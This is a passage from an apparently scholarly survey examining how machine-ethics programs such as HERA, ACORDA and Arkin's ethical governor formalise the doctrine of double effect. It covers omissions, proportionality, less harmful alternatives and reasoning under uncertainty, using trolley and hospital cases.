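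Berreby and colleagues had cited triple effect as a reason to represent intentions explicitly, but left it for future work. Despite its earlier claim, the Rensselaer group returned to the subject in the 2018 paper on the RAIR Lab list. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had used the calculus to model several versions of double effect.

A program might instead derive the agent's intention from Kamm's three signs. The test of persistence is easy to run on a planner, because one can change the case so that the trolley will jump over the man and see whether the planner adds the extra push. A planner whose only goal is to save the five would add it, since they die without it. By Kamm's own test, that planner would intend to hit the man in Loop, and triple effect would forbid it to turn the trolley.

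## Omissions and allowing harm

An agent can bring about a death by doing nothing, for example by leaving a sick person untreated, so the doctrine has to cover omissions as well as acts. It is tempting to assume that people intend the harm they do and merely foresee the harm they allow. Foot rejected this assumption. Someone who wants another person dead may deliberately let him die, while the tram driver kills a man he has no wish to kill. Her other cases include all four combinations:

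| | The death is a side effect | The death is a means |
|---|---|---|
| The agent kills | Doctors make a gas that saves five patients, but its fumes kill another patient who cannot be moved | Doctors kill a man to get spare parts for people who need them |
| The agent lets someone die | Doctors withhold a scarce drug from one patient, who needs all of it, and give it to five who each need a fifth | Someone refuses a beggar food because researchers need bodies |

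The closest comparison to the scarce drug case is a hospital version of the beggar's case, in which doctors withhold treatment from a patient so that they can use his organs to save five others. The doctrine permits them to withhold the drug but not the treatment, even though they let one patient die and save five in both cases. A program that applies the doctrine must therefore be able to recognize that a death is a means even when no act of the agent caused it.

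The gas case supports Foot's preferred distinction between injuring people and failing to help them. The patient killed by the fumes dies as a side effect, just like the patient who goes without the drug, yet making the gas seems wrong. She suggested that we see refusing the beggar food as closer to an injury, because the agent aims at his death.

### Doing nothing as an option

In every trolley case that Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote for ACORDA, the agent can watch without intervening. They did not label the resulting deaths as intentional, so the ban on intentional killing always leaves the agent this option. But the ban would also permit someone to watch because he wanted the five people in the trolley's path to die.

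Berreby and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that people can be responsible for failing to rescue a drowning child. But their program has to select either the push or the switch, so it never evaluates doing nothing. If a programmer let it select neither, doing nothing would always count as permissible, because each of the program's rules prohibits a particular action and there would be no action to prohibit.

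Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, by contrast, treated doing nothing as a decision like any other. If the agent does nothing, the trolley hits five people, and they assumed that five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. Doing nothing is therefore unacceptable in both Switch and Footbridge. Pushing the man is also unacceptable, so the agent in Footbridge has no acceptable decision.

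In one of Foot's examples, a tyrant threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. The doctrine is supposed to let us refuse, because we foresee the torture of the five but do not intend it. Under the rule of Bonnemains and colleagues, refusing would fail the proportionality test. ACORDA avoids this problem in the footbridge case because it rules out pushing the man before it compares the number of deaths, so the only option left is to watch.

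For HERA, Lindner and colleagues listed refraining in Switch as "not applicable" in their table but called it permissible in their text. Read literally, their formulas make it impermissible, because refraining has no direct consequences in HERA. The agent therefore has no good consequence to intend, which violates the third condition, and the utilities add up to 0, which violates the fifth condition's requirement of a positive sum.

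Under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's conditions, an act with no effects fails F2 and F3a. If a programmer defined watching as an act in the Footbridge case, the agent would still have no permissible option. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cited a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, in which people judged a human or a robot that either acted or failed to act in a dilemma. They judged the robot differently from the human, so a designer cannot assume that people will view a robot's inaction as they would a person's.

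In the planning version, doing nothing is the empty plan, which always passes the do-no-harm rule because it contains no actions to leave out. The Asimovian rule forbids the empty plan whenever another plan would have avoided the harm. The empty plan fails the double-effect rule in both trolley cases, because five deaths and one survival add up to −4. Pushing the man also fails that rule, so Footbridge has no permissible plan.

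The do-no-harm rule can treat stopping a treatment differently from never starting it. Suppose a patient is ill, and a plan relieves the illness but then stops the treatment, so the illness returns. The rule forbids this plan because leaving out the last step would have avoided the harm, but it permits doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues contrasted their rule with one that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994, which accepts harm at the end if the same harm was present at the start. That rule would permit both the plan and doing nothing.

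### Defaults in causal models

The but-for test does not distinguish acts from omissions. If the agent in Switch had thrown the switch, the five would have lived, so his failure to throw it is a but-for cause of their deaths. The test also counts far more people as causes than most people would accept, because anyone who did not make a donation that would have saved a particular person is a cause of that person's death. Foot observed that most of us allow people in poor countries to starve, but that this is not the same as sending them poisoned food.

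HERA avoids this result only because of how the modeler writes the equations. The equation for the five deaths is `five_die := not throw`. HERA's definition allows the absence of an action to be a cause, so not throwing the switch causes the deaths. But the conditions for double effect apply to the consequences of a separate variable, `refrain`. If one sets `refrain` to false and changes nothing else, `throw` is still false and the five still die, so refraining does not cause their deaths.

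The agent always does exactly one of the two, so `not throw` and `refrain` have the same value whichever he chooses. Yet replacing one with the other in the equation changes both verdicts:

| Equation | If the agent throws the switch | If the agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| `five_die := not throw` | The act saves the five and kills the one. Permissible. | Refraining causes nothing. Not applicable. |
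| `five_die := refrain` | The act kills the one but does not save the five. Forbidden. | Refraining kills the five. Forbidden. |

To test whether throwing the switch saves the five, the modeler sets `throw` to false and leaves `refrain` false too. The agent then neither throws the switch nor refrains, which is impossible. In this situation the five die under the first equation and live under the second, because each equation contains a default assumption about what happens if the agent plays no part. The first default fits the story better, since the trolley is already heading for the five, but the modeler has to know this and write it into the model.

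Defaults also decide the case of the scarce drug. Suppose the doctors can give it to the one patient, to the five or to nobody, and each patient dies by default:

- `one_dies := not give_to_one`
- `five_die := not give_to_five`

Giving the drug to the five does not cause the one patient's death, because he would also have died if the doctors had given it to nobody. HERA therefore permits it. By the same reasoning, HERA permits giving the whole supply to the one patient and letting the five die.

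Foot thought we are bound to save the five. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed in a reply printed after Foot's essay. She argued that if the doctor uses the drug for a patient who needs it, none of the others can complain that it was owed to him. HERA's verdict fits Anscombe's view, while the planning version would forbid giving the drug to the one because the final state contains five deaths. Anscombe added that if the doctor gives the drug to nobody, he wrongs all of them, but HERA's table would mark this option "not applicable".

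The gas case raises a different problem. Its natural equations, `one_dies := make_gas` and `five_die := not make_gas`, are those for Switch with one name changed. Given the same utilities and intentions, HERA must permit both making the gas and pulling the switch. To forbid making the gas, a programmer would have to record which deaths are injuries and which are failures to help. Recording that could also change the verdict on Switch. Foot's driver must injure either five people or one, so he should injure as few as possible. But the bystander in most of the programs would injure one person to help five, as the doctors do when they make the gas.

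Programs that trace causes from one event to the next have the opposite problem. In the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues, only an event can start a chain of consequences. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated, the chain runs from the illness to the death and does not include the doctor. The later definition by Sarmiento and colleagues traces causes back to an action or to the initial state, so it too would attribute the death to the initial state.

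### The organ case as a plan

The planning version makes it possible to see exactly what a program needs in order to forbid withholding treatment for the sake of a patient's organs. One can encode the case as follows:

1. At time 1, an automatic event kills the patient unless the doctor has treated him.
2. The action `transplant` requires the patient to be dead, and gives his organs to the five.
3. At time 3, another automatic event kills the five unless they have received the organs.

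The doctor's goal is for the five to be alive at the end. The plan is to wait until the patient has died and then perform the transplant at time 2. As in Switch, the one death is worth −1, the survival of the five is worth +5, and every action is neutral.

This plan meets all five conditions for double effect. None of its actions is bad in itself, the goal is good and contains nothing bad, and the utilities add up to 4. The patient's death also passes the test for means, since it results from the illness and not from one of the doctor's actions.

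One repair is to let the program delete the effects of automatic events as well. If it deletes the patient's death, he is still alive at time 2, the transplant is impossible and the five die. His death now counts as a means, so the rule forbids the plan. The repair does not change the verdict in the scarce drug case, because the five would recover even if the patient who went without the drug survived.

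However, the same repair would forbid transplants from patients whom doctors had tried their best to save, because those transplants also depend on the donor's death. The program therefore needs a second test of whether the agent could have prevented the death. The Asimovian rule already contains such a test. Adding it would make double effect harder to check, but it would distinguish a donor whom nobody could save from a patient whom the doctor chose not to treat.

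Even with both tests, the rule can be too strict. Suppose doctors withhold the scarce drug from one patient to save five others, and after he dies they use his organs to save a sixth. If their goal is to save all six, his death was avoidable and part of the goal depended on it, so the rule forbids the plan. But they would have withheld the drug even if nobody had needed his organs. To permit this plan and still forbid the original one, the program would need a record of why the doctors withheld treatment. The planning version has a goal for the whole plan but no reason for each omission.

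A programmer could also replace the waiting with an action called `withhold`, whose effect is the patient's death. The original test for means would then forbid the plan. But at any moment there are countless things a doctor is not doing, and the programmer would have to choose which omissions to include.

### Omissions as events

In their 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues made the program generate the omissions itself. An omission occurs when an action is possible, nothing with higher priority displaces it, and the agent does not perform it. Each omission is tied to one action, so an agent that does nothing when five actions are possible commits five omissions.

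An omission leaves the world as it was, but for tracing causes, it is treated as having the opposite effects of the omitted action. For example, turning off a light ends the fluent "the light is on", so omitting to turn it off counts as a cause of the light being on. Likewise, omitting to treat a patient causes the absence of treatment, which is one of the conditions for the patient's death. The chain of events now begins with the doctor, whom the 2015 program left out of it.

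The program's 2015 rules about means would still not forbid the organ case, because they apply only when the harm itself causes a good event or prevents a bad one. Here the patient's death only enables the doctor to choose the transplant, and the transplant prevents the other five deaths. A programmer who wanted to forbid the organ case would have to decide whether the first event in such a chain simply prevents the last or whether the program needs a separate concept of "enabling to prevent". Berreby and colleagues raised this question but left it open.

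The new definition also makes many people causes, since everyone who could have treated the patient omitted to do so. The model's other tests can help distinguish between them. In one example, only a man's doctor could have noticed that he had started using drugs and stopped him early. In another, any of his relatives could have. The doctor's omission passes the test of cruciality, but a single relative's does not, which is a reason to blame the doctor more than any one relative.

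The model's but-for test still has a default built in: when the program reverses an omission, it does not add the further actions that the reversal makes possible. Suppose a doctor fails to wake a surgeon, who could have saved a patient by operating. The program reverses the omission so that the surgeon is woken, but it does not add the operation. The patient still dies, so the doctor's omission fails the test.

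The group returned to omissions in *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), which also covers agents that perform several actions, including simultaneous ones. The framework assesses single actions and plans, and specifies the information each ethical principle requires beyond a factual account of what happened.

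## Proportionality between good and bad effects

Mangan's fourth condition requires a proportionately grave reason for permitting the harm. Programmers have usually implemented this by giving each effect a number and checking whether the good outweighs the bad. Their programs differ in what they add up, and philosophers and lawyers have generally taken the condition to involve more than comparing totals.

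### Sufficient reasons and larger sums

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually read the proportionality condition as a comparison between the extent of the harm and the size of the benefit. It also lists five considerations that the Catholic ethicist Peter Cataldo found in the tradition: how bad the effect is, how much it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strongly the agent is obliged to prevent it. A simple sum of good and bad effects accounts for only the first of these.

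An act may lack a sufficient reason even when its good effects add up to more than its bad ones. In Foot's hospital case, making the gas would save five patients and kill one as a side effect, yet Foot thought it wrong. A sufficient reason doesn't always require a favorable total, either. If two people try to murder a man and he can survive only by killing both, few people would say that he lacks a grave enough reason, even though two die to save one.

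Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre object that the proportionality condition is too vague to explain anything. They argue that once someone states a more specific principle that justifies a particular harm, that principle alone explains why the harm is justified.

The law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers conventionally justify this rule by the doctrine of double effect, but Trumbull (2023) challenges that justification in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*. The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm and, unless circumstances prevent it, to warn civilians of an attack that may affect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who discuss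 the strategic bomber never mention a duty to warn civilians. It concludes that satisfying the doctrine, even with its proportionality condition, is not enough to make a bombing raid permissible.

Walzer's revision of the doctrine brings it closer to these rules. He held that soldiers must intend both to hit the military target and to reduce the harm to civilians, even if they must accept more risk or give up some of the benefit. He called this double intention. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, also objects to mainstream versions of the doctrine, and distinguishes negligent, oblivious, knowing and reckless collateral damage. A program could not distinguish these kinds from the death toll alone.

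### Arkin's armed robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used Walzer's principle in a design for armed robots. A component called the ethical governor checks each proposed use of lethal force before the robot carries it out. It first applies prohibitions from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. It then checks whether the rules of engagement require the robot to fire. If the attack passes both checks, the governor assesses proportionality roughly as follows:

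1. Select the most effective weapon for the target and setting.
2. Consider every position from which that weapon would neutralize the target, and discard those that would violate a prohibition.
3. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position and keep the position with the least.
4. If that amount is acceptable given the military necessity of the target, approve the attack.
5. Otherwise, move to a less effective weapon and repeat. If none is left, the procedure fails.

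Arkin's group implemented a prototype of the governor in a robot simulator. Unlike most double-effect programs, the governor searches for a less harmful way to hit the target, but it stops once it finds a weapon that keeps civilian deaths within a set limit. Suppose a bomb would kill four civilians from the best position, and the limit for this target is five. The governor approves the bomb without checking whether a smaller missile would destroy the same target and kill nobody. To satisfy Walzer, it would have to test every weapon before choosing one.

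The procedure does better on Walzer's demand that soldiers accept risk. It does not weigh danger to the robot, so it would choose a more exposed position if that spared civilians.

### Comparing pairs of events and adding up totals

The double-effect programs differ in what they weigh. The table applies their rules to two variants of Switch. In one, the agent saves one person by killing another. In the other, the agent saves five people, but the diversion leads to two crashes that kill three people each.

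| Program | What the rule requires | One killed to save one | Two crashes killing three each to save five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set program (2015) | No bad event involves more people than a good one | Permitted | Permitted |
| HERA | The utilities of the effects the act causes add up to more than 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Planning version | The utilities of all facts in the final state add up to more than 0 | Forbidden, if no other facts have value | Forbidden, if no other facts have value |
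| Deontic cognitive event calculus, compared with doing nothing | The net utility exceeds a threshold | Depends on who would die first | Forbidden over a long enough horizon |

Berreby and colleagues' 2015 rule applies to pairs of events. An act is impermissible if it causes a bad event involving *N1* people and a good event involving *N2* people, and *N1* is greater than *N2*. Three similar rules cover harms and benefits that come from preventing something. The rules work for the basic trolley case, since swapping the numbers of people on the two tracks makes pulling the switch impermissible.

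But the program never adds the bad events together. In the case with two crashes, it compares the three deaths in each crash separately with the five lives saved, so the act passes both comparisons even though six people die. The program can also be too strict. If one crash kills three people but the act prevents three other crashes that would have killed two each, the program compares three with two and forbids the act, even though the act saves six people. A programmer could change either verdict by grouping the people differently.

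These rules also apply only to acts that have both good and bad effects. Suppose nobody is on the main track and the agent turns the train onto the man on the side track for no reason. There is no good event to compare with his death, so the proportionality rules do not apply. The program's other rules do not forbid the act either, because turning a train is not wrong in itself and the death is not a means to anything. The program therefore permits the killing, which the doctrine forbids.

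HERA avoids these problems by adding up the values of everything the act causes. The two crashes and the rescue come to −6 + 5 = −1, and one death for one life saved comes to 0. Both fail because Lindner and colleagues require a total above 0. That is still a low bar for a "proportionately grave" reason, since killing five people to save six would pass.

The total also depends on where the modeler puts zero. If each survival were worth 0 instead of +1, throwing the switch would total −1 and HERA would forbid it. A utilitarian would still throw the switch, because doing nothing would total −5. A rule that compares options with each other, rather than comparing one option with zero, can give the same answer on both scales.

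The planning version has a further problem. Lindner and colleagues add up the values of all the facts in the final state, including those unrelated to the plan. Suppose a trolley is heading for one man, and the agent saves him by diverting it onto five people. The final state is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan fails the proportionality condition. If the modeler also lists ten people who are safe at a nearby station, at +1 each, the total rises to 6 and the plan passes. It also meets the other four conditions, because diverting the trolley is neutral, the goal is good and the five deaths are not a means to it.

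Subtracting the value of doing nothing would correct this. With the ten bystanders included, doing nothing would lead to a state worth 14, so the plan makes things worse by 8. The bystanders cancel out because they are safe either way.

### The threshold in the cognitive calculus

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote that the doctrine requires the benefits to outweigh the harm "by a significant amount". Their condition F2 therefore requires the act's net utility, summed over every moment up to the horizon, to exceed a positive threshold γ.

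As printed, F2 cannot count deaths prevented. Only deaths have a value in the simulations, so an act could pass F2 only by bringing a dead person back to life. Yet F2 held in both trolley cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated each case with and without the act, and presumably compared the results.

Even with this comparison, the rule counts a death again at every moment after it happens, so earlier deaths weigh more. In Footbridge, the trolley hits P3 at about moment 3. Without the push, it would hit P1 at moment 4 and P2 at moment 5. If each death counts from the moment of the collision, the running totals are:

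| Horizon | With the push | Without the push | Net utility of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| 10 | −8 | −13 | 5 |

The push fails F2 up to moment 5 and passes from moment 6, although the same people die in each row once the trolley has passed. The counting also explains the odd result when one death is weighed against another. If P1 were alone on the main track in Switch, he would die at moment 4, whereas diverting the trolley would kill P3 at about moment 6. This two-moment delay gives the diversion a net utility of 2, so F2 would allow the agent to sacrifice P3 for P1.

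Even if a programmer counted each death only once, a fixed threshold would require the same margin however many people died. With the threshold γ at 0.5, killing 100 people to save 101 would pass. To require a larger margin when more people die, the programmer would need a ratio, such as two lives saved for each life lost.

### Ranking effects without numbers

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, criticized the 2015 program for basing proportionality only on the number of lives. They wanted a method that could also handle equipment and military goals. In their method, the designer states which facts are proportional to which, instead of assigning numbers. One fact is proportional to another if it is less important or about as important. For instance, hitting somebody who is trying to kill you is proportional, but trying to kill somebody who has hit you is not.

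They also assumed that the relation is transitive, so that if *a* is proportional to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is proportional to *c*. This does not fit well with "close to", because if losing 100 lives is close in importance to losing 99, losing 99 to losing 98, and so on, then losing 100 lives is proportional to losing one.

Most acts have several good and bad effects, so a program also needs a way to compare sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues offered two criteria:

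- **EachForOne.** Every bad fact must be proportional to at least one good fact.
- **OneForEach.** For every good fact, at least one bad fact must be proportional to it.

In their 2016 paper, Bonnemains and colleagues called these the democratic and elitist criteria and illustrated them with Sam, who wants a candy. If Sam steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He thinks the guilt is proportional to the candy and the punishment is not. Stealing therefore fails EachForOne because of the punishment, but it passes OneForEach because one proportional bad effect, the guilt, is enough.

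This shows a serious weakness in OneForEach. Once one mild harm matches each benefit, no further harm can make the act fail. Killing the seller fails both criteria in the paper, where the listed harms are going to jail and never having candy again. If the designer added guilt to the list, OneForEach would approve the killing. The seller's death is not on the list because the framework classifies facts as positive or negative from the agent's point of view.

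In the main test, a military drone is sent to destroy an automated launcher that is programmed to attack an ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can block the missile with its own body, or ignore the missile and destroy the launcher.

Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that losing the drone, failing the mission and endangering the factory are each proportional to keeping the civilians safe. They also assumed that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone.

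| | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Good facts | Civilians safe | Drone undamaged, mission accomplished, factory safe |
| Bad facts | Drone destroyed, mission failed, factory threatened | Civilians harmed |
| Uses a bad fact as a means? | Yes, the drone's destruction | No |
| EachForOne | Passes | Passes |
| OneForEach | Passes | Fails |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on the criterion |

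The doctrine forbids the drone from sacrificing itself because its destruction would be the means of protecting the civilians. Whether the drone may let the missile hit depends on the proportionality criterion. Under OneForEach it may not, so neither option is acceptable.

Destroying the launcher fails OneForEach because harm to civilians is out of proportion to keeping the drone undamaged, which is one of the good facts. The same harm would pass if saving the factory were the only good fact, so a small extra benefit counts against the act. EachForOne does not have this fault, but like the 2015 rule it lets harms accumulate. If one crash that kills three people is proportional to saving five, then ten such crashes are also proportional to saving the same five.

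### Less harmful alternatives

Suppose the agent in Switch has a third option, sending the trolley down an empty track. Turning it onto the man is now clearly wrong, because the agent could save the five without killing anyone. Yet HERA permits it, since the act's effects add up to 4, as before. The 2015 program also permits it, because one death is still fewer than five. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that, in the planning version, a permissible plan need not lead to one of the best reachable states.

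The omission is surprising because one of the traditional statements of the doctrine includes the requirement. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* puts it under the condition on intention: if the agent could attain the good effect without the bad one, "he should do so". A programmer who used only the fourth condition as the rule for weighing effects would miss this requirement.

ACORDA is an exception. After applying its ban on intentional killing, it compares the remaining options and discards those with more deaths. The reluctance condition in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version comes close to this, since they explained it to mean that the action is unavoidable. But their later formalization of it considers only what the agent would do if it had an option with no bad effects, so it would not rule out killing two people where killing one would be enough.

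HERA's Pareto principle is already a partial solution. A programmer could require an act to pass both this principle and double effect. The agent would then have to choose the empty track, which is better for the man and no worse for the five.

This combination would still not enforce Walzer's demand. Suppose a pilot can spare several civilians by flying lower, at greater risk to himself. Each height is worse for someone, so the Pareto principle permits both. To require the lower one, the programmer would have to decide how much extra risk a pilot must accept for each civilian spared.

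A least-harm test would also take more computation in the planning version, because the program would have to search through other plans, as it does for the utilitarian and Asimovian rules.

### Where the values come from

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggested that a system might learn its utility function, but noted that there are good arguments that this can be very hard. Lindner and colleagues used the number of deaths. Bonnemains and colleagues assumed that all human lives are equal, to avoid further ethical problems in comparing them. Counting deaths is reasonable in trolley cases, where the people are strangers and death is the only harm.

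Assigning values is harder when the people affected disagree about what is good for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who gives a dying patient drugs, believing they may shorten her life. Some patients would welcome an earlier death, while others would want every remaining hour to see their families. A program with one fixed utility for death would treat these patients alike. The encyclopedia adds that a patient's consent does not fit naturally into a weighing of harms and benefits.

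Some effects may not be comparable. Bonnemains and colleagues doubted the claim that military robots could be "more ethical" than people, because it suggests that all ethical considerations fit on a single scale. Their utilitarian model can return "undetermined" when it cannot compare the effects. In the drone case, it does so unless the designer ranks effects on humans above effects on goods. With that ranking, the drone must protect the civilians, but the model would also treat a minor injury as worse than the loss of any amount of property. Bonnemains and colleagues called such conclusions questionable.

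In their double-effect model, by contrast, an act fails the proportionality rule and is unacceptable if the designer has not stated that a harm it causes is proportional to some benefit. This is a cautious default for a weapon, but it could stop a rescue robot from breaking a door to reach someone in a fire if the designer had not specified that saving a life justifies damaging a door.

Every effect in HERA has a whole-number utility, so comparing good and bad effects always gives a definite result. Suppose the strategic bomber's raid would kill ten children, each death has a utility of −1, and destroying the munitions plant is the only benefit. HERA permits the raid if the modeler values the plant's destruction at 11 and forbids it at 10.

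## Risk, belief and probability

In the last example, the strategic bomber was certain to kill ten children. Most of the programs described so far also treat outcomes as certain, but agents rarely know exactly what an act will do. The doctrine may not originally have been about harms that were certain. According to *Aquinas's Account of Double Effect*, Aquinas asked whether a man may risk his attacker's life, while modern versions concern acts that cause harm inevitably.

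If an act has a 10% chance of killing somebody as a side effect, the agent foresees only a risk of death. The proportionality condition is the obvious place to account for that risk, and Gury already required a more serious reason when the harm was more probable.

A low probability does not make a harm unintended if the agent needs it as a means. A sniper with one chance in ten of hitting his target still intends to kill. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira (2012), in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, considered a version of Loop in which the man on the side track might notice the trolley and get out of the way. They still counted turning the trolley as intentional killing, because anyone who turns it must hope that it hits the man, since turning it would otherwise be pointless. But the agent only has to hope for the collision, not his death, so the closeness problem remains.

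The risk of death may affect how wrong even an intended killing is. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, imagines someone who spins the barrel of a 1,000-chamber gun, fires at an innocent man and kills him. Lazar thinks the killer wrongs him more gravely if 999 chambers held bullets than if only one did, though he notes that Derek Parfit disagreed. *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty* (2023) explores whether a probabilistic version of double effect is plausible, and argues that we should not expect the seriousness of a wrong to rise linearly with the risk. A program that multiplies each harm by its probability assumes a linear relationship.

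Probability might also explain some of the doctrine's appeal. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* asks whether attacking someone differs morally from harming her as a side effect, apart from the very different chances of harm and benefit that the two usually have. Trolley cases are meant to hold those chances fixed, but a reader may still doubt that a man's body would stop a trolley.

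### Absolute prohibitions under risk

An absolute ban like ACORDA's needs a rule for acts that only might be of the forbidden kind. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolutists have no good one. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we do not know whether he is attacking them deliberately or endangering them innocently. Suppose we may kill a deliberate attacker but are absolutely forbidden to kill someone who endangers others innocently.

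Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible rules:

- **Forbid the act if there is any chance that it is of the forbidden kind.** This would rule out almost everything, because almost any act has some tiny chance of killing an innocent person.
- **Forbid it only if this is certain.** The prohibition would then almost never apply.
- **Forbid it if the chance is above some threshold.** This is the most natural rule, but it gives inconsistent verdicts when risks add up.

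To see the inconsistency, suppose two skiers on separate slopes are each about to kill a different group of ten people. Shooting is forbidden if the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and each skier independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so shooting both is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers the reply that we should judge each shot separately. A marksman would then be allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

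Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, proposing that the threshold apply to each possible victim instead of to the act as a whole. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wronged, so on their view we may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

Huemer objected with a case from a just war. A soldier can end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10%, the rule forbids shooting the brother but not destroying the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

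Another reply is to add up the risks of all the acts in a series. Huemer pointed out that this would forbid almost any system of criminal justice, since even cautious courts will eventually convict an innocent person. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the series. If each juror counted only his own past verdicts, two members of the same jury might need different standards of proof. The maker of a thousand identical robots would have to decide whether each robot gets its own allowance of risk or all of them share one.

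Huemer also considered whether double effect could solve the absolutist's problem with risk. An absolutist could forbid only intentional harm to the innocent and tolerate no risk of it. That might be workable, because a pilot can be sure that he does not intend to kill civilians even if he is unsure whether he will kill any. Jackson and Smith doubted that people can be certain of their own intentions. This objection matters less for HERA, because the programmer lists the intentions explicitly.

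Huemer had a more serious objection, which does apply to programs. Suppose the terror bomber says that he meant to harm whoever was in the city and did not care whether they were innocent. If they had all turned out to be soldiers, his plan would have worked just as well. To reject this defence, the doctrine has to forbid intentionally harming people whom the agent has good reason to believe innocent. The programmer then needs a threshold again, for how probable their innocence must be.

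An alternative is to give the prohibition a large but finite weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scale on which saving lives, however many, is never worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. On this scale, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. The drawback is that once an act saves very many people, saving still more counts for almost nothing.

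### Five people who might escape

Han and colleagues combined logic programming with P-log, a language for reasoning about probabilities. In their version of Switch, the five people on the main track may help each other escape. Each person gets help with probability 3/5, and help reduces that person's probability of dying from 1 to 4/10. The man on the side track will certainly die if the agent throws the switch.

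Each of the five therefore dies with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64 if the agent just watches. Since the program treats their fates as independent, the possible outcomes of watching are:

| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 34.0% | 30.2% | 10.7% |

On average, 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 people die. Yet the program chooses to watch, because its rule multiplies five deaths by the probability that all five die:

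| What one compares | Watching | Throwing the switch | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times the probability that all five die (the published rule) | 0.54 | 1 | Watching |
| Expected number of deaths | 3.2 | 1 | Throwing the switch |
| Probability that more than one person dies | 94% | 0% | Throwing the switch |

The published rule counts four deaths the same as no deaths. This would be correct if the five could only all live or all die, for instance if their survival depended only on whether the trolley's brakes worked.

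Han and colleagues then raised the probability of death for someone who gets help from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability that all five die rises to 0.254, the product passes 1, and the program throws the switch. They concluded that a system must account for the level of uncertainty to make an appropriate moral decision. The advice is sensible, but the example does not support it. Even if help always worked, each of the five would have a 40% chance of getting none, so the expected number of deaths would be 2. A program that weighed expected deaths would throw the switch in every version.

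### A push that the man might survive

In their revised Footbridge case, Ian can shove a man off a bridge in the hope that he lands near a switch, survives and turns the trolley onto an empty track. The man has a 0.7 probability of landing near the switch, and if he does, he has an even chance of surviving. If he misses the switch, he lands on the track and dies, although his body may stop the trolley. If he lives, he may take revenge on Ian.

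The program assigns each outcome a utility and picks the option with the higher expected total. In the first published run, watching scores −0.8404 and shoving scores −0.7567, so the program shoves the man. These figures fit a probability of 1/2 that each of the five gets help, but the printed code uses 3/5. With 3/5, watching scores −0.537 and shoving scores −0.539, so the program would watch instead.

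The total also leaves out most of the risk to the man. He dies with probability 0.65, but his death counts only if his body stops the trolley, or if he lands on the track and the five also die. If he dies near the switch, the program counts only the danger to the five. Revenge has a utility of −10, ten times as bad as a death. In one run, the five are sure to die unless Ian acts, and the shoved man is sure to survive and save them, yet the program still chooses to watch when the chance of revenge is 60%. Han and colleagues accepted this as putting the decision maker's own safety first, but it is hard to see how the risk of revenge could be a proportionately grave reason for letting five people die.

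More importantly, Han and colleagues' program omits the ban on intentional killing, so it only compares expected utilities. The program recommends the shove, but they wrote that double effect forbids it, because Ian uses the man as a means even though he hopes the man will live. They thought that triple effect permits the shove.

### Judging an agent on incomplete evidence

Han and colleagues also reasoned from the position of a jury. A man has died on the track. Witnesses saw Ian on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. Ian may have pushed the man on purpose or bumped into him by accident. An accident is more likely if Ian was running or the bridge was slippery, and each of these conditions has a prior probability of 0.4.

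The program returns a guilty verdict if the probability of an intentional push is above 0.95 and a not-guilty verdict if it is below 0.6. In between, it returns no verdict, which Han and colleagues took to mean that the jury needs more evidence.

| What the jury knows | Probability that the push was intentional | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ian was running and the bridge was slippery | 0.05 | Not guilty |
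| The bridge was slippery | 0.29 | Not guilty |
| The bridge was not slippery | 0.80 | None |
| Ian was not running and the bridge was not slippery | 0.97 | Guilty |

The third figure follows from the printed probabilities, although the paper gives 0.79. If the jury knows nothing about either fact, the same probabilities give 0.597, and the program narrowly acquits Ian.

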